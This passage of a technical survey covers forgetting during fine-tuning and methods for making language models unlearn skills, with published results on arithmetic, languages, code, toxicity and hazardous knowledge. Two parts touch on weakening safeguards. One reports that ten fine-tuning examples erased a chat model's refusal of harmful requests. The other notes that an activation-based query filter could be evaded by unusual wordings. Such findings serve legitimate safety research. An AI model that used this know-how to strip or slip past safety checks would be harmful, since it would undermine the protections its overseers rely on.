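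The model can perform both skills, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 bring both losses to zero. Training on the sum of the two losses reaches these values, but training on multiplication alone does not, because it stops at the first point where multiplication works. Interference also depends on how the skills use the weights. If multiplication depended on w₁ − w₂ instead, each step would raise one weight as much as it lowered the other, and subtraction would not get worse. Training one skill can even improve another that shares its weights, as when arithmetic training improved entity tracking in Llama-7B.

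Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

### Lost, hidden or unused

Suppose a model that could multiply is fine-tuned on customer-service conversations and then gets 47 × 86 wrong. This could happen for several reasons, all of which produce the same test score. The model's weights may no longer support multiplication. It may have learned to give short replies, which leave no room for intermediate steps. Or it may still multiply when told to, but otherwise give a customer-service reply, such as suggesting that the customer check the invoice.

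Brief retraining can show whether an ability that seems lost is really gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during those 150 steps and to 96% for copies saved at the end of the stage, so the model had kept almost all of the facts.

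This test works well for facts because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. For a skill such as multiplication, training on half of the problems would also teach the model the other half, so only the speed of recovery is informative.

A tester can detect a change of format by asking the same question in another form, allowing written working, or offering a choice of answers. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found most forgetting in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. This suggests that much of the knowledge survived, but the two kinds of test also covered different subjects. Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same ability in both forms.

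If fine-tuning changes when a model tends to use an ability, a tester should be able to detect this by changing the prompt or asking for the ability explicitly. Refusing harmful requests is a clear example of such a tendency. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%.

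Training can also weaken old knowledge and hide it at the same time. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer two sets of facts whose answers came from separate lists, then trained it on new facts with answers from the second list only. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then declined slowly. Training on the new facts had shifted the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards the second list. When the researchers subtracted this shift, recall no longer collapsed and only declined slowly.

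Palit and colleagues found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. Removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. Without this edit, the old facts recovered when the new ones were arbitrary facts about invented people, but not when the new facts were about real products, so more training does not reliably undo the damage. The team suspects that the shift persists as long as it helps the model guess the new answers.

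### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix:

new matrix = frozen matrix + scale × A × B

A is a tall, narrow matrix and B is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

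Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on programming and on mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers. The general score is the average of three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, measured late in training. LoRA used rank 256, except for the general score of 50.9%, which comes from rank 64.

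| Training data | Best new-skill score, full | Best new-skill score, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics, questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

In programming, LoRA clearly preserved more of the model's other skills than full fine-tuning did. In mathematics, it preserved hardly any more and learned much less from raw text, so full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off. Full fine-tuning changed the weights in 10 to 100 times as many independent directions as LoRA typically allows, which may be why LoRA fell behind. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that multiple-choice tests like these understate forgetting in tasks that require writing.

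Later work makes LoRA's advantage look less dependable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA can forget less even when both methods learn the new task equally well, but some choices of scale and step size made LoRA forget more. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA as more sensitive to these settings than full fine-tuning. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, LoRA both learned less and forgot more. They used the same small step size for every method, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA.

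### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning often does less damage to a model's other skills than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with many settings. At equal scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp drop in those abilities.

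Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the model's outputs move from those of the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of answer probabilities p and q is:

KL(p, q) = sum over all answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Suppose the task is to write 12 as a product of two whole numbers. The original model answers "3 × 4" 60% of the time, "2 × 6" 10% of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer can raise the two in proportion, to 86% and 14%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use "2 × 6" raises that answer to nearly 100%. Both trained models are right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.36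 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

In a small image-recognition network, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96), but it was a weaker predictor in the language models (R² = 0.71). The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly even in the small network (R² of at most 0.58). The researchers also worked out which correct labels lay closest to the small network's original outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of answers to learn from matters more than the type of training.

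Learning from mistakes does not seem to explain the difference. A form of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as the usual kind. A method that used fixed examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised training.

Theoretical work shows how training on correct examples can do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and finds that fitting the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a model mixes an old and a new behaviour, and supervised training on the new one alone drives the share of the old one to zero. Reinforcement learning avoids this in the same analysis, but its target there explicitly includes the old behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025)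 found that supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the model's initial outputs cluster around a single peak. With several peaks, which is probably more like a language model, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question whether the KL divergence explains forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified the attention heads that mattered for the task. After supervised training, 52% of the original model's important heads were still important, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier skills, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues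 measured it on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they did not compare two separate ways of training the original.

Joshi and colleagues' results more strongly challenge the idea that supervised training itself is the problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with many step sizes and batch sizes. On tool use, one supervised run scored only 1 percentage point lower than the best run but kept 9 points more of the earlier skills. They also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution. The table shows the results, in percentage points, when they chose settings for both learning and retention.

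| New task | Gain, supervised | Gain, self-distillation | Loss on old skills, supervised | Loss on old skills, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| US bar examination | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

Supervised training does about as well as reinforcement learning on two tasks and clearly worse on the third. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation, likewise found that step size mattered much more than whether the student learned from its own outputs. Both results suggest that developers can often get the benefit without reinforcement learning. They are also consistent with the explanation by distance, since smaller steps may keep the outputs closer to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the settings but still found a gap, so the gap probably depends on the task and on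 how widely the settings are searched.

### Can a skill have weights of its own?

If each skill had its own weights, a developer could train those and leave the rest alone. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, argue that this is impossible because of how models store features, meaning recognisable properties of a text, such as that it mentions a price. A model has far more features than entries in its internal lists of numbers. It therefore gives each feature a direction, and these directions overlap slightly:

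reading of feature i = strength of i + sum of (strength of j × overlap of i and j)

Varied text activates few features at once, so the sum stays small. Narrow fine-tuning changes this, for example if a developer trains a model on invoices, where multiplication and prices always appear together. Separate directions for the two features then have little benefit, and the theory predicts that they merge into one halfway between them. When the model later processes multiplication in a geometry problem, it detects both multiplication and a price, each at half strength. The answer changes if this raises a currency symbol's score above the correct next token's.

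Chen and colleagues derived the merging of features from a simplified mathematical model. In real models, they counted how often a wrong token overtook the correct one on general text after fine-tuning. With their training method, AEGIS, this happened 26 to 35% less often than the average for the other methods. But AEGIS directly penalises such changes, so this result does not show that merging features caused them.

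The claim about separate weights follows from the assumption that every weight channel responds at least slightly to features of other skills. This is plausible, since Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the same 28 neurons for sums and for dates. But the assumption doesn't specify the size of the overlap, and a small overlap may do little harm. CLUE, one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, is meant to locate the weights relevant to a task, and it freezes half of the model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the new task, followed by average accuracy on 44 general tests.

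| Model | All weights trained | Half frozen (CLUE) | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% / 39.1% | 40.5% / 40.1% | 41.8% / 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% / 66.8% | 72.3% / 66.9% | 73.9% / 68.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.5% / 55.3% | 76.3% / 56.2% | 80.1% / 58.4% |

Freezing half of the weights did no visible harm and may have helped slightly, though some differences are small enough to be chance. Half of a model is a very coarse selection, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a small set of weights would work. Skills in an ordinarily trained model probably can't be perfectly isolated from one another, but a developer can still limit the damage by choosing which weights to train.

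### What the remedies cost

Smaller steps are the simplest remedy, but they lengthen training. Marek and colleagues found that once steps are small, halving their size doubles the number needed to reach the same loss, with little further benefit for the old skills. Finding good settings also takes work. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations per task for supervised training, although a simple search over four did as well on two of their three tasks. They could not detect harmful settings from the new task alone, so developers have to keep testing old skills. However, testing three of the nine old skills led them to the same choices as testing all nine.

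Mixing in old data, known as replay, works like adding the subtraction loss in the two-weight example. Developers often lack the original data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues sampled text from the model before fine-tuning and penalised changes in its predictions on that text:

total loss = loss on new task + λ × KL(original predictions, new predictions)

The small transformer learned all four tasks without forgetting any when it used examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself. The penalty also nearly eliminated forgetting in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Simply training that model on another model's pretraining text made forgetting worse, perhaps because it had to learn that text as well.

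Replay adds computation to each step, but it allows larger steps, so training can finish sooner. Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. After Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Chen and colleagues add that a small sample of general text will miss rare features and leave them unprotected. AEGIS is designed to get more out of each sample by limiting how much the correct token's lead over each competing token can change. It takes about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same data.

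Other methods train only some of the model's layers on the new task. When Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers, accuracy on old questions after sequential training rose from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use old data reached at most 22%.

LoPT, the method in *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), stops the new task's gradient halfway down the network. The upper half learns the task, while the lower half learns only to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input. Ordinary training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 69.7% to 46.6%, whereas LoPT raised it to 72.1%. LoPT also used less memory and ran faster, because the gradient passed through fewer layers. With reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as ordinary training.

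The likely drawback of LoPT is that the lower layers cannot learn anything specific to the new task. That matters little for a model that can already do school mathematics, but it could matter for a new skill. In the small transformer that learned four-digit multiplication, the first of the two layers had to learn to pair up the digits, and LoPT would have blocked the training signal it needed for this.

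## Training a model to lose a skill

A developer removing a skill tries to damage that skill without causing the damage to other skills that can also occur when adding one. Several training methods can reduce a model's score on the forget set to chance, but they usually do some damage to the skills it should keep. It is hard to predict whether the model will also fail on similar questions outside the forget set, and even if it does, its activations may still contain the right answers. Methods that don't use training switch off neurons or block the answer when the model's activations look typical of the unwanted skill.

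Most of the training methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss is low if the model still behaves well on the retain set, and α sets how much this loss counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Raising the loss

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. Its weakness is that the loss has no upper limit. In the earlier example with two weights, both start at 1 and the multiplication loss is 4. An ascent step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.2 and 0.6 and raises the loss to 16. The gradient is now twice as large, so the next step raises the loss to 64, and the one after that to 256. The subtraction loss also rises, from 0 to 1.44 after the first step and 12.96 after the second.

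Gradient difference counteracts this damage with ordinary training on the retain set:

total loss = −(loss on forget set) + (loss on retain set)

*FIT to Forget* (2026) put Llama-2-7B-Chat through 300 unlearning requests in a row. Gradient ascent alone reduced the model's score on the GSM8K math word problems to zero, compared with 27% for a reference model. When ordinary training on retained data was added, the model still scored 20%, but when a KL penalty on changes in its predictions was added instead, the score again fell to zero.

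Even with a retain term, gradient difference rewards the model for being as wrong as possible on the forget set. Lee and colleagues used it to remove Korean from a small model that had learned English and Korean. At the largest step size they tried, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1, far higher than the loss of an untrained model that gave every token the same probability.

### Making the model uncertain

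The maximum entropy method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it sees text from the forget set:

forget loss = KL(model's prediction, uniform distribution) = log(number of tokens) − entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is. The maximum-entropy training loss cannot fall below zero, so training has a natural end point. In the Korean experiment, maximum-entropy training raised the prediction loss to 12.4 and no further. The model's tokeniser has about 256,000 tokens, and an even spread over them gives a prediction loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45.

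A model behaves differently after maximum entropy training than if it had never learned the skill. A model that had never learned to multiply would probably still answer 7 × 8 with a number, though the wrong one. After maximum entropy training, the model is as likely to answer with a letter or a bracket as with a digit. If the training steps are too large, the model also becomes uncertain on the retain set.

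### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's output and changes its internal activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The developer picks one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed during training. The two losses are squared distances:

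forget loss = ‖activations on forget text − c × u‖²

retain loss = ‖activations on retain text − original activations‖²

The number c sets how far training pushes the activations. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which keeps the compute low enough for large models. An early version pushed the activations in a meaningful direction, the difference between the activations for prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing". The final version uses the random direction instead.

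The forget set contained biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, not test questions. For Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, accuracy fell from 75% to 31% on the biosecurity questions and from 50% to 29% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. On a smaller model, three older methods left biosecurity accuracy between 44% and 60% and lowered MMLU scores by about 7 points or more.

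The average MMLU score doesn't show how unevenly the losses fell. Scores in virology and computer security dropped steeply, while those in college biology and computer science held up. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which contains little to protect these neighbouring subjects. The researchers had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and computer science text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, since similar text could teach the model what it was meant to forget. A developer who wants to remove multiplication but keep addition faces the same problem, because the best examples for protecting addition involve the same numbers and kinds of word problem as multiplication.

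After RMU, models tend to produce nonsense on the forgotten subject. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers an explanation. If training pushes the activations of every token in a forget text towards the same vector, they no longer carry information about the preceding tokens. The next-token scores then become close to random, and the model has little confidence in any continuation.

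RMU does not transfer easily to newer models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for retained knowledge, so a perfect result would be 1. RMU raised this product from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but by at most 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B. An adaptive version of RMU scored zero on Mistral because the model's general knowledge had fallen to chance. Their own version, which changes the direction of the activations but not their length, did best on three of the models and scored zero on Llama. The best value of α varied widely between models, so some of these failures may come from poor settings.

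In the same study, Atil and colleagues tried to remove a model's tendency to produce toxic language. An approach like RMU reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while a different forget loss reduced it by 6 to 24%. For that loss, they trained linear probes to detect toxicity at nine layers and then trained the model until its activations no longer pointed along the probes' directions. The directions differed considerably from layer to layer, which may be why changing a single layer achieved so little.

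### The three methods on arithmetic

In their arithmetic experiment, Lee and colleagues also used gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU to try to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million weights. They ran gradient difference and maximum entropy for only 10 steps, and RMU for 500. The table shows accuracy for some of the step sizes they tried, with step sizes given in millionths.

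| Method and step size | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient difference, 7 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Gradient difference, 8 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Gradient difference, 20 | 18.3% | 0% |
| Gradient difference, 30 | 80.3% | 28.0% |
| Maximum entropy, 60 | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Maximum entropy, 90 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| Maximum entropy, 300 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
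| RMU, 6 | 75.8% | 22.8% |
| RMU, 8 | 61.5% | 6.8% |
| RMU, 20 | 14.0% | 0% |

Gradient difference is erratic. The model forgets almost nothing at a step size of 7 and almost everything at 8, yet it forgets less at 30 than at 20. Maximum entropy is easier to control, and a developer who can accept 13% accuracy on multiplication and division loses almost no accuracy on addition and subtraction. RMU, which did best on hazardous knowledge, does worst here. All four operations use the same numbers and many of the same neurons, so scrambling the activations for 7 × 8 probably also disturbs those for 7 + 8.

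Every method lowered scores on addition and subtraction by at least 6 points when it brought scores on multiplication and division close to zero. Korean was easier to separate from English. With gradient difference and maximum entropy, the loss on English rose from 4.94 to no more than 5.08. RMU damaged the retained skill in both experiments.

The multiplication problems in the arithmetic experiment used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 400 possible pairs. The test problems were new, but a model could have answered them from a memorized table, and training on the forget set could have erased most of that table entry by entry. The experiment therefore can't show whether forgetting would spread to pairs that the forget set does not contain.

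### Random answers and how far forgetting spreads

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested this kind of spread on 21 tasks, including science questions, common sense, mathematics and grammar. They reduced every question to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 1,000 examples of a task with correct answers, and then trained it on the same examples with random ones:

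forget loss = −log p(randomly chosen answer | question)

The choice was made afresh on each pass through the data. If the two options are A and B, the average loss is therefore

−½ log p(A) − ½ log p(B)

which is lowest when the model gives each option a probability of ½. With two options, training on random answers has the same goal as maximum entropy. It included no retain set, since the researchers wanted to know what happens to new questions of the same kind.

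They used two measures of success. The forget gap is the distance from guessing:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − ½

The forget ratio is the share of the possible loss that occurred:

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) ÷ (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the gap is 0.35 and the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125, so the model has lost an eighth of what it could lose. The ratio is useful because a final score alone doesn't show how much the model has lost. A score of 55% indicates successful forgetting if the model started at 95%, but not if it started at 56%.

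The models learned to give nearly random answers to the training questions. On new questions, the results ranged from complete forgetting to almost none.

| Task | What it tests | Accuracy after forgetting | Forget gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | whether one text follows from another | 50% | 0 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 50% | 0 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 50% | 0 |
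| PIQA | everyday physical common sense | 69% | 0.19 |
| SciQ | science questions | 76% | 0.26 |
| MultiNLI | whether one text follows from another | 79% | 0.29 |
| ARC Easy | easier school science | 86% | 0.36 |

Training stopped once test accuracy fell below 50%, or after 100 passes through the data. An accuracy of 86% therefore means that 100 passes of training on random answers barely affected accuracy on new questions. Zhang and colleagues say that forgetting spreads in entailment tasks (judging whether one text follows from another) but not in science or common-sense tasks. This pattern is only rough, because MultiNLI, which tests entailment, and ARC Challenge, which tests science, don't fit it.

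When the training and test tasks differed, how much a model forgot depended mostly on the test task and much less on the training task. For example, after training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess on entailment. For many tasks, training on random answers to some other task caused more forgetting than training on random answers to the task itself. A developer could therefore fail to remove the intended skill and instead damage another that nobody was testing.

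Several simple explanations for the pattern of forgetting failed. Training on 100 examples instead of 1,000 caused less forgetting on some tasks, but the overall pattern was similar. Training on the wrong answer every time, instead of a random one, gave the same pattern, and so did repeating the experiment with GPT-J and with the much smaller GPT-2. Difficulty did not predict forgetting either. The model kept its skill on ARC Easy but lost it on the harder ARC Challenge.

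Two properties of a task weakly predicted how far forgetting spread. It spread further if the model had been less confident in the correct answers beforehand, and if the model's activations varied little from one question to the next. The second result suggests that narrow tasks are easier to forget than broad ones. Neither property predicted which individual questions a model would forget. The order of learning weakly predicted this, since the questions a model learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

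Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model still contained the information. They trained a linear probe on activations from the fifth-to-last layer to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probe worked about as well after the random-answer training as before, even on tasks where the model could now only guess, so the training had changed how the model used the information without removing it.

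For RMU, by contrast, linear probes at every layer did only slightly better than chance in the tests with hazardous knowledge. This is evidence of a deeper change, but a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The researchers also suspected that RMU obscures knowledge more than it removes it. A retraining experiment is a stricter test. In image recognition, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that several methods made a network stop naming a class of images altogether, yet a linear probe could still recognise the class, which it could not do in a network trained from scratch without those images.

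Nobody seems to have repeated the random-answer experiment on newer models, so its task-by-task results may not carry over. Related work supports the general finding that forgetting spreads unevenly. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) reports that, after unlearning facts, Llama 2 7B still gave rephrased versions of the forgotten answers a probability of up to 17%. Forgetting did spread in programming. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), a model was trained to forget its own solutions to a set of Python exercises. Afterwards it could solve none of the test problems under strict checks, but it could still solve mathematical word problems. However, a single wrong character can make a program fail, so the model could score zero after losing little of its skill. Another method in the study, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, slightly improved its programming.

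### Adding and subtracting task vectors

The methods so far require a loss designed for forgetting. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed to train the model on the unwanted skill and then apply the change in reverse. The change is the task vector:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

new weights = original weights + λ × task vector

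A positive λ adds the skill and a negative λ removes it. In the two-weight example, one training step on multiplication moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.4), so the task vector is (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting this vector from the original weights gives (0.2, 0.6) and raises the multiplication loss from 4 to 16. The loss on the subtraction task is 1.44 whether one adds or subtracts the vector, so adding and removing the multiplication skill both interfere with subtraction.

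A single step of gradient ascent leads to the same point. Over many steps, however, ascent speeds up as the loss grows, while ordinary fine-tuning slows down as the loss approaches zero, which limits the length of the task vector. The developer can also choose λ afterwards by testing several values, without further training.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight recognition tasks, such as identifying car models and traffic signs. They also measured accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection, to check for damage. These are the averages for the largest version of CLIP.

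| Change to the model | Eight target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but had little effect on the target tasks. In another experiment, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic comments, and the resulting task vector was subtracted from the original model. The share of generated texts that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity above ten billion.

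Adding task vectors also worked. A CLIP model with two task vectors added reached an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and with all eight added it reached 91.2%. Most of the vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which probably limited interference. The exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as different kinds of digit recognition. Multiplication and addition are also similar tasks, so subtracting a vector for one would probably affect the other more than these results suggest.

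Later work gives reasons to read the 2022 results more cautiously. Brief fine-tuning often changes how a model uses an ability without building or destroying it, as in the small counting models, where a few neurons accounted for the change. Subtracting such a change may leave the ability in place and only make the model less likely to use it. This may have been enough for GPT-2, because toxic language is itself a tendency. Deleting neurons can get a similar result to task vectors, also with little compute. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots used this method to reduce the share of toxic texts from GPT-2 Large from 3.5% to 0.3%, with the same small rise in perplexity.

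### Deleting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots call their method selective pruning. It runs the model on the forget set and the retain set and compares how active each neuron is:

importance of a neuron for a data set = average absolute activation on that data set

score = importance for forget set ÷ (importance for retain set + a tiny constant)

A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on program code and 0.1 on other text has a score of about 6. The method sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, typically 2% at a time, and then recalculates all the scores, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part. The method needs no gradients, and a single consumer graphics card was enough for models with almost 7 billion weights.

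The model's accuracy on general text fell gradually as it lost accuracy on code. In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, reducing next-token prediction accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced it by 5% on general text, and an 80% reduction on code came with a 20% reduction on general text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, because Python shares more neurons with those languages than code does with general text.

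How a model was trained seems to affect how well its skills separate. Pruning MLP neurons in a smaller OPT model produced a 60-point difference between the loss on code and the loss on general text. In a Pythia model of similar size, the difference was 46 points. OPT's training used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although the models also differ in other ways.

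In a later comparison, *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) used pruning on several models to remove either mathematics or Python programming and keep the other. Pruning removed mathematics and preserved programming. But when the task was to remove programming and preserve mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of their neurons deleted. This is probably because many neurons have several uses. In Gemma-2B, for instance, neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and brackets also responded to numbers.

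### Intervening while the model runs

If a neuron has several uses, one can change its value only when it seems to be serving the unwanted skill. Li and colleagues developed Neuron Adjust for this purpose. The method first records each neuron's values on the forget set and the retain set and summarises each as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. When the model later runs on a new question, the method checks which curve makes the neuron's current value more likely. If it is the retain curve, nothing changes. If it is the forget curve, the method usually replaces the value:

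new value = retain mean − retain deviation × (value − forget mean) ÷ forget deviation

Suppose a neuron has mean 2 and deviation 1 on mathematics, and mean 0 and deviation 0.5 on programming. A value of 3 is one deviation above the mathematics mean. The method moves it to the programming curve and reflects it to the other side of the mean, which gives −0.5. The reflection is an extra penalty that makes the original skill harder to carry out. The probability of making the change is

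likelihood under forget curve ÷ (likelihood under forget curve + likelihood under retain curve)

which is almost 1 in this example. Li and colleagues applied the method to the 0.5 to 3% of neurons whose means differed most. More adjustment led to more forgetting, with little effect on MMLU but some loss in the retained skill.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons of an MLP layer together. It draws a box around the activations that the forget set produces:

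mean − α × deviation < activation < mean + α × deviation, for every neuron

Here α sets the size of the box. If the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the system stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the questions from GSM8K. No programming questions fell inside until α exceeded 20, and then only a few did at first.

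On four models with 2 to 70 billion weights, Key Space Detection usually lowered the score on the target skill by more than 80% and the scores on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. Li and colleagues also used both methods to remove seven languages, one at a time, from Llama-3-8B, and tested the results with reading comprehension questions. Neuron Adjust could remove English, Spanish or Hindi without much damage to the other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic clearly damaged at least one other. Key Space Detection left the other languages largely intact. These figures are the best of three runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the methods typically work.

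Setting up either method for Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but neither method changes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the added check, so the methods are only useful where a company controls access. Even there, the check may be easy to evade. It catches a question only if every one of thousands of neurons falls within its range, so an unusual wording that pushes a single neuron outside would get through. Li and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to do this.

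### Whether a data set can capture a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method can only remove a skill that a data set captures, and Li and colleagues say the same of theirs. Training methods also depend on the forget set. A data set always has features besides the skill, and a method may respond to those. The questions in GSM8K are short stories in English about shopping, animals and money, and many need addition as well as multiplication. A box around their activations may therefore block an addition problem about marbles but not the bare question "47 × 86". Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether deleting neurons in their own experiments removed the model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text that looks like a programming question.

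Testing on more examples from the same source does not settle this, because those examples share the same features. The derived capabilities that Yoon and colleagues describe, such as a way of reasoning or a habit of using tools, can also survive after the model stops producing any of the original answers. A better test for multiplication would vary everything except the operation, using bare equations, word problems, program code and questions in other languages. The retain set needs equally varied addition problems. Otherwise a method can pass the test by making the model worse at all word problems.

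Removing one skill while keeping another also assumes that the two can be separated, which better examples can't guarantee. Li and colleagues say that removing a skill while keeping one that closely depends on it will require a finer analysis than theirs. Long division, for example, uses multiplication at every step. A model that had truly lost multiplication could still divide only by memorising results or subtracting repeatedly.

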